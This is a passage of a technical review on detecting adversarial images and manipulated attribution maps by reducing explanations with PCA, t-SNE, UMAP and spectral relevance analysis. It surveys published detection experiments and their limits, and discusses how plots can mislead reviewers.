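Bergam and colleagues also prove a limit on how isolated a point can look in a t-SNE plot. They measure isolation as the width of the empty gap between the point and all the others, divided by the diameter of the others, or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1. For a large dataset, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the data, and in practice it seldom exceeded 0.2. This is because the neighbour probabilities give every point, even a distant outlier, a minimum total weight, and t-SNE can match this weight only by drawing the point near some of the others.

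They tested this on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. By their definition, all 50 frauds were outliers in the original data. PCA kept most of them apart from the other transactions, but t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP also hid distant outliers and tended to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often left them at the edge.

Liu and colleagues observed much the same with images. They used t-SNE to plot the activations of a network trained on CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-10 test images and photographs of textures. Some textures landed inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles, although their activations resembled those of both textures and CIFAR-10 images.

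A simulation by Liu and colleagues suggests why. They moved a new point in small steps between the centres of two overlapping clusters while keeping the rest of the plot fixed. Between 47% and 48% of the way, the point's position in the plot jumped from one cluster to the other. An ambiguous point therefore looks like a clear member of whichever cluster it lands in.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, the perturbation score, measures how far a point moves in the plot when its original data change moderately. They report its performance as AUROC, which here is the probability that a random texture scores higher than a random CIFAR-10 image. Guessing gives 0.5. The perturbation score's AUROC averaged 0.75 in the three clusters, compared with 0.698 for kernel PCA and 0.410 for a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data. They picked these clusters because t-SNE had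 misplaced textures there, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods would rank on other images.

The score is also slow to compute. It took 35.2 seconds per point on a laptop, so 10,000 images would take about four days. An approximate version that skips unpromising points averaged 0.47 seconds per point, so 10,000 images would take about 80 minutes.

### Reading distance, density and isolation off a plot

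The width of a gap in a t-SNE or UMAP plot is a poor guide to how different two groups of maps are. A gap in a PCA plot is more informative, because PCA never places maps further apart than they originally were.

A two-dimensional plot can also misrepresent density. t-SNE adapts its neighbourhood widths to each region, so a sparse group can look as compact as a crowded one. PCA can create dense areas by flattening the data. Ros and colleagues applied it to 1,000 points spread over five faces of a hollow cube, and four of the faces collapsed into lines that looked like dense bands. If normality were scored by kernel density in that plot, a new map would score as most normal when it fell in one of those bands.

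A point plotted in the middle of a cluster may be an extreme outlier, as in the fraud data, and a benign map can look isolated because of a placement error. Clear separation of a whole group can also mislead. If a researcher plots 500 benign maps with 500 manipulated ones that share a faint pattern, the manipulated maps may be one another's nearest neighbours and form their own cluster. But when a working check examines a single manipulated map with the same pattern, no similar maps are present, so its nearest neighbours are benign.

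Some systems have classified inputs by their position in a plot. *Visualizing histopathologic deep learning classification and anomaly detection* describes a tool that divides tissue images into tiles and places up to 100 of them in a t-SNE plot of 13 known classes. The tool uses each tile's position to decide whether it belongs to a class or is an undefined outlier. This can work if unfamiliar tiles land between the clusters, but an unfamiliar tile that t-SNE places inside a cluster gets that cluster's label.

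### An early comparison on adversarial images

In 2021, before these theorems, Steinberg and Munro asked which method best displays ordinary adversarial examples. Besides the one-step attack, they tested a ten-step attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that still changes the classifier's prediction. The table again gives the share of altered images that appear next to unaltered images of the predicted class.

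| Method | Ten-step attack | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, altered images included | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| t-SNE, altered images included | 99.5% | 21.4% |
| PCA, altered images included | 40.6% | 19.7% |
| UMAP, altered images added afterwards | 13.8% | 12.0% |

A high score is no advantage for an anomaly detector, because at 99.5% nearly every altered image sits next to ordinary images of the wrong class, where it may look normal. The Carlini-Wagner images scored low with every method. Steinberg and Munro noticed that altered airplane images gathered just outside the airplane cluster, possibly because the attack changes the images so little. PCA's low scores are also no reason to avoid it in a detector, since two components can hardly keep ten classes apart and the study did not test PCA with more.

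### Scoring in one space and viewing in another

The usual advice is to compute the anomaly score in the full space, or in a few tens of dimensions, and to use the two-dimensional plot only for inspection. This is sound because the detector doesn't need to use the same coordinates as the person inspecting the plot. For Grad-CAM maps from a network like ResNet-50, the detector may not need a reduction, because the coarse grid has only 49 numbers and a few thousand reference maps are normally enough to estimate their covariance.

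Gradient maps have so many coordinates that noise can swamp a small manipulation in the full space. A few tens of PCA components, together with the reconstruction error, are a reasonable compromise. UMAP subtracts the distance between a new map and its nearest reference map before positioning the new map, so using ten or twenty dimensions instead of two would not recover that distance.

Even with the two spaces separated, the plot can mislead the person who reviews the alarms. If the detector correctly flags the map at (0, 0, 1), the reviewer will see a point in the centre of the benign cloud and may well dismiss the alarm. The software should therefore colour each point by its anomaly score, state how unusual its reconstruction error is, and display the closest reference maps beside the new one. An image of the difference between the map and its PCA reconstruction would also help, because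 it shows where the map departs from the benign pattern.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

Practitioners often keep enough components to explain 95% or 99% of the variance. The three-axis example shows why this is unreliable for detection. The table gives the reconstruction error for two manipulated maps, one at (0, 0, 1) and one at (0, 10, 0), which is 5 standard deviations out on the second axis.

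| Components kept | Explained variance | Typical benign error | Error at (0, 0, 1) | Error at (0, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.2% | 2.0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 99.92% | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The reconstruction error detects only the map at (0, 10, 0) when one component is kept, and only the other map when two are kept. The best number of components therefore depends on the attack, and explained variance gives no information about attacks. Combining the reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance on the retained components would detect both maps with two components, so the choice of score matters as much as the number of dimensions.

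Criteria for tuning plots do not resolve this either. Jung and colleagues choose t-SNE's perplexity by how well a decoder reconstructs held-out data, which favors faithful embeddings of normal data. Liu and colleagues look for the perplexity above which spurious small clusters largely disappear. On one mouse brain dataset, their method gave a perplexity of 95, while three others gave values between 10 and 145.

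A defender can choose the number of components by measuring detection directly. The defender fits PCA to one set of benign maps, then tries, say, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 components on other benign maps and on manipulated maps made for the purpose. For each number, the defender sets the threshold to flag 1% of the benign maps and records how many manipulated maps exceed it, then chooses the number that detects the most. Setting the final threshold then requires fresh benign maps, and estimating the final detection rate requires fresh manipulated maps, because the comparison may have favoured a number that happened to suit the maps used in it. With 200 manipulated maps and a detection rate near 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so a small lead for one setting may be due to chance.

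This procedure assumes that future attacks will change maps in much the same way as the held-out ones, which one-class detection was meant to avoid assuming. A defender who tests only plain squares may choose a number of components that works badly for maps copied from other images. The defender can guard against this by leaving out one type of attack at a time, choosing the number using the others, and testing detection on the type left out. If a detector catches 95% of squares and 40% of copied maps with 20 components, but 85% of squares and 60% of copied maps with 60 components, the larger number is probably the better choice against a realistic attacker.

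The held-out attacks must also come from the same network and attribution method as the maps to be checked. Some should be designed to lower the anomaly score while changing the map. Without them, the result does not apply to an adaptive attacker, who can look for changes that the chosen components and the reconstruction error both miss.

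## Observational studies that map the explanations of whole datasets

The proposed check assumes that a benign reference set can show what normal maps look like. Several research groups have tested part of this assumption by computing attribution maps for a whole dataset, reducing them to a few dimensions and looking for clusters. Most were searching for shortcuts that a classifier had learned from ordinary images. Their results show how benign maps are distributed, but not how often a check would catch a forged map or raise a false alarm.

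### How spectral relevance analysis works

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) so that people would not have to inspect thousands of maps one at a time. The researchers applied it separately to each of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs.

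SpRAy starts with an LRP map for every image of the class. It lays a 20 by 20 grid over each map and sums the relevance in each cell, which leaves 400 numbers per map. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave qualitatively the same results, so the rough position of the relevance was enough to separate these groups.

The next step links each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps. The entry $w_{ij}$ of the affinity matrix $W$ is 1 if either map is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The graph Laplacian is

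$$L = D - W, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j w_{ij}$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is always 0, and the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of unconnected pieces in the graph.

Suppose there are five maps, three all linked to one another and two linked only to each other. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the trio and the pair changes them to 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one eigenvalue is now zero, but the largest jump, called the eigengap, still comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two loosely connected groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which makes classes with different numbers of images comparable.

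The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each map its coordinates, called the spectral embedding. A standard clustering method then groups the maps. A t-SNE plot is an optional last step that only displays the result.

This procedure is better at finding recurring patterns than single forged maps. Every map has at least $k$ links, so a disconnected part of the graph must contain at least $k+1$ maps. With 2,000 maps, $k$ is about 8. A lone forged map would get about eight links to benign maps, each with a weight of 1 no matter how far away the forged map was. The spectral embedding would therefore tend to place it near those neighbours.

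### Shortcuts in photographs of horses, boats and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises small patches of an image statistically. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%, but the network's horse maps formed a single group while the Fisher vector classifier's formed four. The example maps from the Fisher vector classifier showed relevance on a horse and rider, on hurdles and other riding equipment, or on the photographer's watermark mentioned earlier, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

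The tag accounted for two of the four groups, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, probably because it occupies a different position in each once all the maps have the same shape. A single strategy can therefore produce more than one group. When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the same procedure to the photographs themselves, the groups reflected colour and composition rather than the tag.

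The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water around them. The boats often appeared in its maps as evidence against the class because they covered the water.

The network also had a shortcut, which an earlier manual inspection of its maps had missed. A small group of aeroplane maps had high relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network needed square pictures, so the software had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain blue strips. Replacing this padding with random noise sharply lowered the aeroplane score, and padding other photographs with sky blue raised it.

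### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They computed their t-SNE or UMAP plots from the coordinates of the spectral embedding, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues had computed their t-SNE plots from the neighbour graph. The groups in the new plots closely match the cluster labels. This match isn't independent evidence that the groups are real, because the labels and the plots come from the same coordinates.

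Reading 1,000 lists of eigenvalues by eye is impractical, so the extension gives each class a separability score. It divides the maps into clusters in several ways, calculates how far apart the clusters are compared with the spread inside them, and averages the results:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C\in\mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

Here $\mathbb{K}$ is the set of clusterings and $R(C)$ is the separability of clustering $C$. People then inspect the classes with the highest scores. Anders and colleagues found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, mannequin heads in pictures of stoles, and Chinese characters across pictures of cartons this way. The "laptop" class stood out because it contained a large cluster of nearly identical pictures, which shows that duplicates in a dataset can also produce a conspicuous group.

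To test the score, Anders and colleagues looked for shortcuts by hand in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 random ones. The score was good at identifying classes with shortcuts among the top 20, but little better than chance in the other two sets. Not all of the lowest-scoring classes were free of shortcuts. They acknowledge that their labels reflect a subjective understanding of the images.

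### Tests with known groups

An experiment with coloured digits avoids subjective labels. For each of the ten digits, Anders and colleagues trained a network on a dataset in which 20% of that digit's images had a distinctive colour. They then coloured every validation image to see how heavily the network relied on the colour.

The separability score was high for the networks of six digits. Five of these networks fell below 30% accuracy on the coloured images, so they had clearly learned the shortcut. In the sixth, for the digit 1, the colour affected the predictions comparatively little. The network for the digit 8 often misclassified coloured digits as 8s, yet its score was close to zero. Whether the maps form a visible group therefore does not always show whether a shortcut affects the predictions.

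Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, examined SpRAy under harder conditions. They compared methods for correcting a classifier that uses a shortcut. Most of these methods require labels for which images contain the misleading feature, so they ran them once with the true labels and once with labels derived from SpRAy. The data included artificial pictures of squares and photographs of faces with a watermark that was usually bolder when the person was smiling. They made two versions of each dataset, one with the misleading feature distributed symmetrically across the classes and one with it distributed asymmetrically.

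Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the data scarce and the correlation strong, as they may be in medicine. Very few images broke the correlation, for example by showing a smiling person with a faint watermark. In an easy case, with half of all handwritten zeros coloured red, the maps formed two distinct groups. Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy performs poorly with complex features and severe imbalance, although they know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand.

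The proposed check would normally face severe imbalance, because manipulated maps should be rare. SpRAy has trouble with small groups, and one reason may be that the neighbour graph imposes a minimum group size. A score for each map, such as the distance to its nearest reference maps, does not have this limit.

### Brain scans and a disputed feature

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied networks that distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 people without the disease, and kept each person's scans in the same data split.

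Software often removes the skull from a scan before classification, leaving only the brain. Tinauer and colleagues prepared scans with and without this step, each in greyscale and in three black-and-white versions that removed most of the texture. They trained separate networks on each of the eight versions. Mean accuracy was 71% on greyscale scans with the skull and 82% on those without it. One black-and-white version without the skull also reached 82%, so the networks could classify the scans equally well with almost no texture. The LRP maps showed high relevance along the brain's outline, which skull removal had created.

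Tinauer and colleagues also analysed the maps with spectral clustering and t-SNE, but comparing the eight versions is enough to support their conclusion. They interpret the outline as a shortcut. This is partly a medical judgement, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and the brain's shape may carry real information about the disease. An embedding can show that some maps emphasise the outline, but not whether the outline is a valid sign of the disease.

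Benign maps can also change after retraining. In this study, maps from the greyscale networks trained on images with and without the skull had an average correlation of only 0.13, although both retraining and skull removal contributed to the difference.

### UMAP on attacked images

*Explainable AI for Inspecting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Klawikowska, Mikołajczyk and Grochowski, Gdańsk University of Technology, 2020) applied UMAP to the explanations of attacked images. The study used pictures of cats and dogs and two kinds of attack. The fast gradient sign method changes many pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. The one-pixel attack searches for a single pixel that can be altered to change the predicted class.

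One study inspected LRP maps of individual images and applied UMAP to LRP signatures for an overview of the dataset. These signatures are lists of relevance scores taken from the network's last layer. Unlike an attribution map, a signature does not record where in the image the relevance lies, so two images could have similar signatures even if an attack had moved the relevance in one of them from a dog's head to the background.

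Klawikowska and colleagues describe their work as a qualitative analysis of which images are more or less vulnerable to attack. It is a direct precedent for examining attacked images through reduced explanations, but because it is qualitative, it can't provide a detection rate or false-alarm rate. Both attacks in the study produce ordinary adversarial examples, so it also doesn't show where a deliberately forged map would fall among the reduced explanations.

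### Many explanations of one scan

*ExpLIMEable*, by Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues, describes an interactive tool that plots different explanations of the same image. The tool uses LIME, an attribution method that divides an image into regions, blacks out random combinations of them and records how the prediction changes. A linear model fitted to these results gives each region a relevance score. The scores depend on settings such as the method used to divide the image.

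For each of six brain scans, three with a tumour and three healthy, the tool's developers computed LIME explanations under 500 combinations of settings and used UMAP to arrange them in two dimensions. Users can move around the plot and compare the explanations. The differences between a scan's explanations come from LIME, because the image and the classifier stay the same.

A similar procedure might help with the image-conditional test described earlier, which lacks a sample of benign maps for the image being tested. The defender could explain a new image with many settings and check whether the accompanying map falls among the results. This could expose a map that someone replaced after it was computed. It would be less useful against an altered image, because the attack might change the explanations under all settings in the same way. Laguna and colleagues built the tool to study LIME's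 sensitivity and did not propose this use.

### Rare but honest explanations

In these studies, a small, isolated group may consist entirely of genuine maps, which is a problem for the proposed check. For the "swimming trunks" class, Anders and colleagues displayed the three clusters that contributed most to the separability score. The first two contained valid examples of swimming trunks, and only the third, which showed men's bare upper bodies, revealed a shortcut.

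Lapuschkin and colleagues saw something similar in a network that played the video game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. They analysed 931 moments from one game. The largest group of maps came from the early period, when the wall was mostly intact. A smaller, clearly separate group came from the end, after the network had dug a tunnel and sent the ball behind the wall, a strategy human players also use. The late maps would have looked highly abnormal against a reference set collected only from the early game.

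An unusual map can also be genuine and reveal a bad strategy by the network. In one of the Gdańsk examples, the network recognised a dog behind bars by the bars, because most training pictures with bars showed dogs. An alarm might still be useful in such a case, provided that the reviewer doesn't take it as proof of an attack.

Calibrating a check's false-alarm rate does not prevent it from flagging every benign image that depends on a rare strategy. Suppose 0.5% of benign images depend on one such strategy and the target false-alarm rate is 1%. The check could flag all of those images and still meet its target. If they all came from one hospital, half of the false alarms would affect that hospital's patients. The choice of score also affects whether these images are flagged. Among 2,000 reference maps, about 10 would show the strategy. The distance to the fifth nearest map could therefore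 stay within that group, but the distance to the 50th nearest would always reach outside it.

A defender can use SpRAy to look for such groups before calibration and collect more images of each. Adding these images to the benign reference set reduces false alarms but also gives an attacker more maps to imitate. If maps centred on a watermark count as normal, a forged map of that kind may go undetected.

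Manipulation can look different from a shortcut learned from correctly labelled images. Anders and colleagues made two versions of CIFAR-10 using the same small grey patch. In one, they added it to 25% of the airplane images, and in the other, they used it as a backdoor trigger on 10% of all images, which they relabelled as airplanes. They scored each image labelled "airplane" by how far its network activations lay from the average along the main direction of variation. The score identified the backdoored images perfectly (AUROC 1.0) but barely beat guessing for the correctly labelled airplanes with the patch. This test used activations rather than attribution maps. Most of the backdoored images also showed other objects, so they would have been unusual airplanes even without the patch.

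### Choosing clusters by eye

Analysts choose most of the settings in these studies and decide what each group means. Anders and colleagues, for example, varied the number of clusters from 2 to 32 and compared maps from several layers of the network. With so many options, an analyst is likely to find some group that looks meaningful, and t-SNE or UMAP may exaggerate how separate it is from the others. A few well-chosen examples can then make a mixed group look uniform. Counting how many maps inside and outside the group show the supposed feature would be more informative.

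Changing the feature in the images gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether the classifier uses that feature. The table shows the results for four features that appeared in groups of maps.

| Class | Feature highlighted in the maps | Result of changing the images |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | Source tag | In example pictures, removing the tag lost the label "horse", and adding it to a car produced that label |
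| Aeroplane | Padding at the edges | Noise in place of the usual padding sharply lowered the aeroplane score |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Pattern of the cut pieces | Adding the pattern to every validation image caused accuracy to collapse |
| Garbage truck | Watermark | Adding the watermark to every validation image had only a slight effect |

The garbage truck maps formed one of the clearest clusters in the published UMAP plots, but the watermark had little influence on the predictions in this test. The equivalent experiment for the proposed check is to manipulate maps deliberately and count how many the detector finds.

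## Experiments that detect adversarial images from their explanations

In closely related experiments, several groups altered images to change a classifier's prediction, then tried to detect the alteration from the explanation. Most of their attacks were designed without regard to the attribution map, so they produced ordinary adversarial examples.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, measured how widely a map's scores spread. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a network to recognise the explanations of altered images. Ko and Lim used the reconstruction error of gradient maps. Vardhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ExAD*, combined five attribution methods. The main experiments in all four studies used attacks that were not designed to manipulate the map, though Vardhan and colleagues also ran a separate test with attacks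 that were.

The table lists the set-ups of the experiments, which used several standard attacks besides the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. PGD, BIM and MIM repeat FGSM in smaller steps. JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount. DeepFool looks for a very small change, and the Boundary attack needs only the predicted label.

| Experiment | Data and classifier | Explanation | Attacks | Detector's training data |
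|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | MNIST with a small convolutional network; CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ResNet and DenseNet | Leave-one-out scores | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, Boundary, JSMA | 1,000 altered images and their originals |
| Fidel and colleagues | MNIST with a small convolutional network; CIFAR-10 with ResNet-56 | SHAP values of the second-to-last layer | A wide range, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner | Clean images and at least 10,000 altered ones |
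| Ko and Lim | MNIST with a small convolutional network | Gradient maps | FGSM, PGD, MIM | Benign maps only |
| Vardhan and colleagues | MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks | Five attribution methods | BIM, MIM, JSMA, three versions of Carlini-Wagner | Benign maps only, or benign maps and attacks |

### Learning from benign maps alone

Ko and Lim's detector is the closest to the proposed check. They trained its ten small networks, one for each digit, only on the gradient maps of MNIST's 60,000 training images. To test the detector, they altered all 70,000 MNIST images, kept those whose prediction changed, and compared their gradient maps with those of the 10,000 clean test images.

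When each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average AUROC for telling altered images from clean ones was 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for both PGD and MIM. Smaller changes were harder to detect. At 0.05, the AUROC for FGSM is 0.930 in the detailed results but above 0.95 in the main text. Ko and Lim rank their method first or second among five detectors, but they took the other four detectors' results from another paper, so the classifiers and images may have differed.

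Replacing these networks with PCA or kernel PCA would be a fairly small change. A network that compresses maps to 64 numbers using only linear layers can't achieve a lower squared error than PCA with 64 components, and if it matches PCA's error, it gives the same reconstructions. Ko and Lim's networks also use ReLU, so their reconstructions can follow curved arrangements of benign maps, as those of kernel PCA can.

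Kernel PCA's reconstruction error levels off for very distant maps, while a network's can keep growing. A network may also reconstruct some strange maps well, because training on benign maps never penalises it for doing so. The results therefore make it plausible that a kernel PCA score would work, but they don't show how well.

Vardhan and colleagues trained 50 reconstruction networks per dataset, one for each combination of class and attribution method. The five methods were LRP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients during the backward pass) and pattern attribution (a relative of LRP that uses learned patterns). The system flags an image if any of the five networks for its predicted class classifies its attribution map as abnormal.

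They set each threshold so that a network flagged at most 0.2% of benign validation maps, which means the five networks together could flag at most about 1%. On correctly classified test images, the false-alarm rates were 0.62% for MNIST, 0.85% for FashionMNIST and 0.82% for CIFAR-10. The system caught every altered image in 17 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and 99% in the other.

These rates are impressive, but each was measured on at most 100 altered images. Even a detector that catches all 100 could have a true detection rate of about 97%. In the earlier example of a service that receives 10 attacks among 10,000 images a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would produce about 80 false alarms for 10 true ones.

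The choice of target classes may have made detection easier. Vardhan and colleagues always pushed an image towards the next class in the dataset's list. In CIFAR-10, this meant pushing cats towards deer and dogs towards frogs, but never cats towards dogs. A cat's attribution map might be harder to tell apart from a dog's than from a deer's, so an attack from cat to dog might be harder to detect.

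Vardhan and colleagues also tried plain gradient maps but dropped them because the maps' performance on validation data was "unacceptable". Ko and Lim used the same kind of map with apparent success. Both findings can be right, because a high AUROC does not guarantee good detection at a very low false-alarm rate, and Vardhan and colleagues allowed each network a rate of only 0.2%. They also needed the maps to work on harder datasets than MNIST.

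### Measuring the spread of the scores

Yang and colleagues started from a simpler observation. They computed maps by leave-one-out attribution, which sets one feature of the image to zero at a time and records how much the predicted class's probability falls:

$$\phi_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the image without feature $i$, and $c$ is the class that the network predicts for the full image. The scores of altered images were more spread out than those of clean ones. The measure of spread was the interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles of the scores.

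Low confidence may explain part of this effect. Suppose there are two classes, and removing a pixel lowers the predicted class's score by 0.5 before the network converts scores to probabilities. A probability of 50% would drop to 38%, but a probability of 99.3% would drop only to 98.9%. Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image close to the border between classes, where every pixel has a large effect on the probability. A clean but ambiguous image is also close to the border, so it could cause a false alarm.

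An attacker can avoid this by altering the image further, until the network is confident in the wrong class. Yang and colleagues found that the interquartile range detects these images poorly. Their full method, ML-LOO, also computes leave-one-out scores for neurons in hidden layers and combines the spreads of the scores with a logistic regression trained on clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, its AUROC was between 0.981 and 0.999 for the six attacks.

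The interquartile range of a map's scores does not depend on where the relevance lies, so shuffling the scores does not change it. The proposed check, by contrast, compares maps position by position. A map copied exactly from another image would also have that image's normal interquartile range. ML-LOO therefore gives little information about how maps are distributed in explanation space.

Leave-one-out attribution is also slow. If each colour value counts as a feature, a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 extra runs of the network and a 224 by 224 image needs 150,528.

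### Detectors trained on attacks

To test how well ML-LOO detects attacks it wasn't trained on, Yang and colleagues trained it only on Carlini-Wagner images and applied it to other attacks. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet. The detection rates are for a threshold that flags 1% of clean images.

| Attack tested | AUROC, trained on the same attack | Detection rate | AUROC, trained on Carlini-Wagner only | Detection rate |
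|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0.997 | 92% | 0.994 | 82% |
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 89% | 0.992 | 72% |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 46% | 0.984 | 45% |
| FGSM | 0.997 | 82% | 0.796 | 4% |

The detector transferred well to some attacks but almost completely failed on FGSM. The JSMA row also shows that AUROC can be a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.958 for the Carlini-Wagner attack but detected only 7% of the altered images at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

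Detection performance varied even between settings of the same attack. Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on Carlini-Wagner images that the network misclassified with varying confidence. Its AUROC was 0.988 for high-confidence images, 0.840 for another set of mixed confidence and only 0.711 for low-confidence images. The regression may have given most weight to hidden layers that reveal confident errors. Three other detectors had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.65 on the mixed set.

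Fidel and colleagues had much better results with unfamiliar attacks. They used SHAP, which estimates contributions with a formula from game theory for dividing a coalition's winnings among its members. They scored the neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer instead of pixels. For CIFAR-10, each of 64 neurons gets one score for each of the 10 classes, which makes a signature of 640 numbers. Like the LRP signatures that Klawikowska and colleagues used, this signature has no spatial layout.

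Their detector, a small neural network, had an AUROC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. They then left one type of attack at a time out of the training data and tested the detector on that type. The AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.965 and 0.973. However, they counted versions of the same algorithm as separate types if the versions measured the size of the change to the image differently, so the training data could still include attacks closely related to the one left out.

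The variety of training attacks probably explains much of the difference from ML-LOO. Vardhan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced their reconstruction networks with classifiers trained on both benign and altered maps. When the training data included all six attacks, these classifiers detected 98% to 100% of the altered images. When it included only one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, detection of MIM fell to 89% on MNIST and 86% on FashionMNIST, and detection of JSMA fell to 87% on CIFAR-10. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023; first presented at a conference in 2020) reports separate results for familiar and unfamiliar attacks, using an ensemble of attribution-based detectors.

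Wang and Gong (2021), in *Adversarial example detection based on saliency map features*, used maps from several layers of the classifier. They found that the unnormalised maps of clean and altered images differed increasingly from layer to layer. This supports the earlier suggestion that a defender who rescales maps should store the original total separately, since the overall size of the scores may help reveal an attack.

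Fidel and colleagues also used UMAP in a way that resembles the proposed check, fitting it to the training signatures and then projecting the test signatures into the same embedding. For CIFAR-10, the plot showed ten clusters of clean images, one for each class, and a separate cluster of altered images. This separation is more informative than it would be in a plot of the training signatures, because UMAP was not fitted to the test signatures.

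The training set contained 10,134 altered CIFAR-10 images, and Fidel and colleagues do not mention removing them before fitting UMAP. If they remained, an altered test image could land near altered training images. If UMAP were fitted only to benign explanations, it would probably place the same image among benign ones, because the embedding would contain no altered images. The UMAP plot led Fidel and colleagues to train their detector on the full signatures, so their AUROC does not measure detection from UMAP coordinates.

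### A detector that depended on one setting

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) examines AmI, a method that Tao and colleagues introduced in 2018 for face recognition. AmI identifies neurons that respond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, strengthens them, weakens others, and raises an alarm if the predicted identity changes. The reasoning is that a sound prediction should depend on facial features that people can recognise, so emphasising those features should not change the prediction.

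The method replaces the activation $v$ of each chosen neuron with

$$v' = \epsilon v + \left(1-e^{-(v-v_{\min})/(\beta\sigma)}\right)v$$

where $v_{\min}$ and $\sigma$ are the minimum and standard deviation of these neurons' activations, and $\epsilon$ is 1.15 by default. The setting $\beta$ controls the strength of the change. For an activation 3 standard deviations above the minimum, the default $\beta=60$ multiplies it by about 1.20, while $\beta=5$ multiplies it by about 1.60. A smaller $\beta$ therefore disturbs the network more and is likely to change more predictions, whether or not anyone has attacked the image.

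Tao and colleagues reported a detection rate of 97% for one patch attack, which pastes a visible patch onto the picture. With the default setting, Ma and Ye detected 19%. They reached 97% by changing $\beta$ to 8, and matched the published rates for other attacks with values between 8 and 19. A defender who does not know which attack is coming cannot choose $\beta$ to suit it.

The published test set contained only altered images, so it could not be used to measure false alarms. Ma and Ye generated 6,705 images with the Carlini-Wagner attack and counted an image as benign if the original network still recognised the person. With $\beta=5$, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that fooled the network, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 benign ones, or about 92%. Because the benign images were failed attacks, the false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs could be different, but it would have to be far lower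 for the detector to be usable.

Ma and Ye also report that detection varied with the operating system and the software framework, but each comparison involved at most four successful attacks. The evidence that detection is sensitive to $\beta$ is stronger. That sensitivity is a good reason to tune any adjustable setting, including the kernel width in kernel PCA, on different attacks from those used for the final test.

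### Reducing the images instead of the maps

In *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection Filtering and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Koroma, Narteni and colleagues (2025) used UMAP to reduce the pixels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, rather than attribution maps, to 2, 3, 5 and 10 dimensions. They labelled each point as clean or altered, then used interpretable classifiers such as decision trees to derive if-then rules from the coordinates. "Explainable" in the title refers to these rules. They report detection with no false positives or false negatives.

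If the result holds, reduction can expose an attack without using attribution. But Koroma and colleagues describe transforming the clean test images with UMAP, then attacking the images and embedding the altered set, which suggests two separate UMAP runs. Coordinates from separate runs are not comparable. They noticed that the digit 1 moved from the bottom left of the plot to the bottom right when they embedded 10,000 MNIST images instead of all 70,000. If there were two runs, a decision tree could reach zero errors by learning which run produced each point.

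The doubt grows because the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the MNIST classifier with only 2.4% of its images, compared with 99.5% for CIFAR-10. Most of the MNIST images labelled as malicious therefore did not fool the classifier, and if they also differed little from the originals, a shared embedding should place them close to the originals. A simple control would be to split the clean images into two halves, embed each half separately and look for rules that separate them. If such rules exist, perfect separation is not evidence of an attack.

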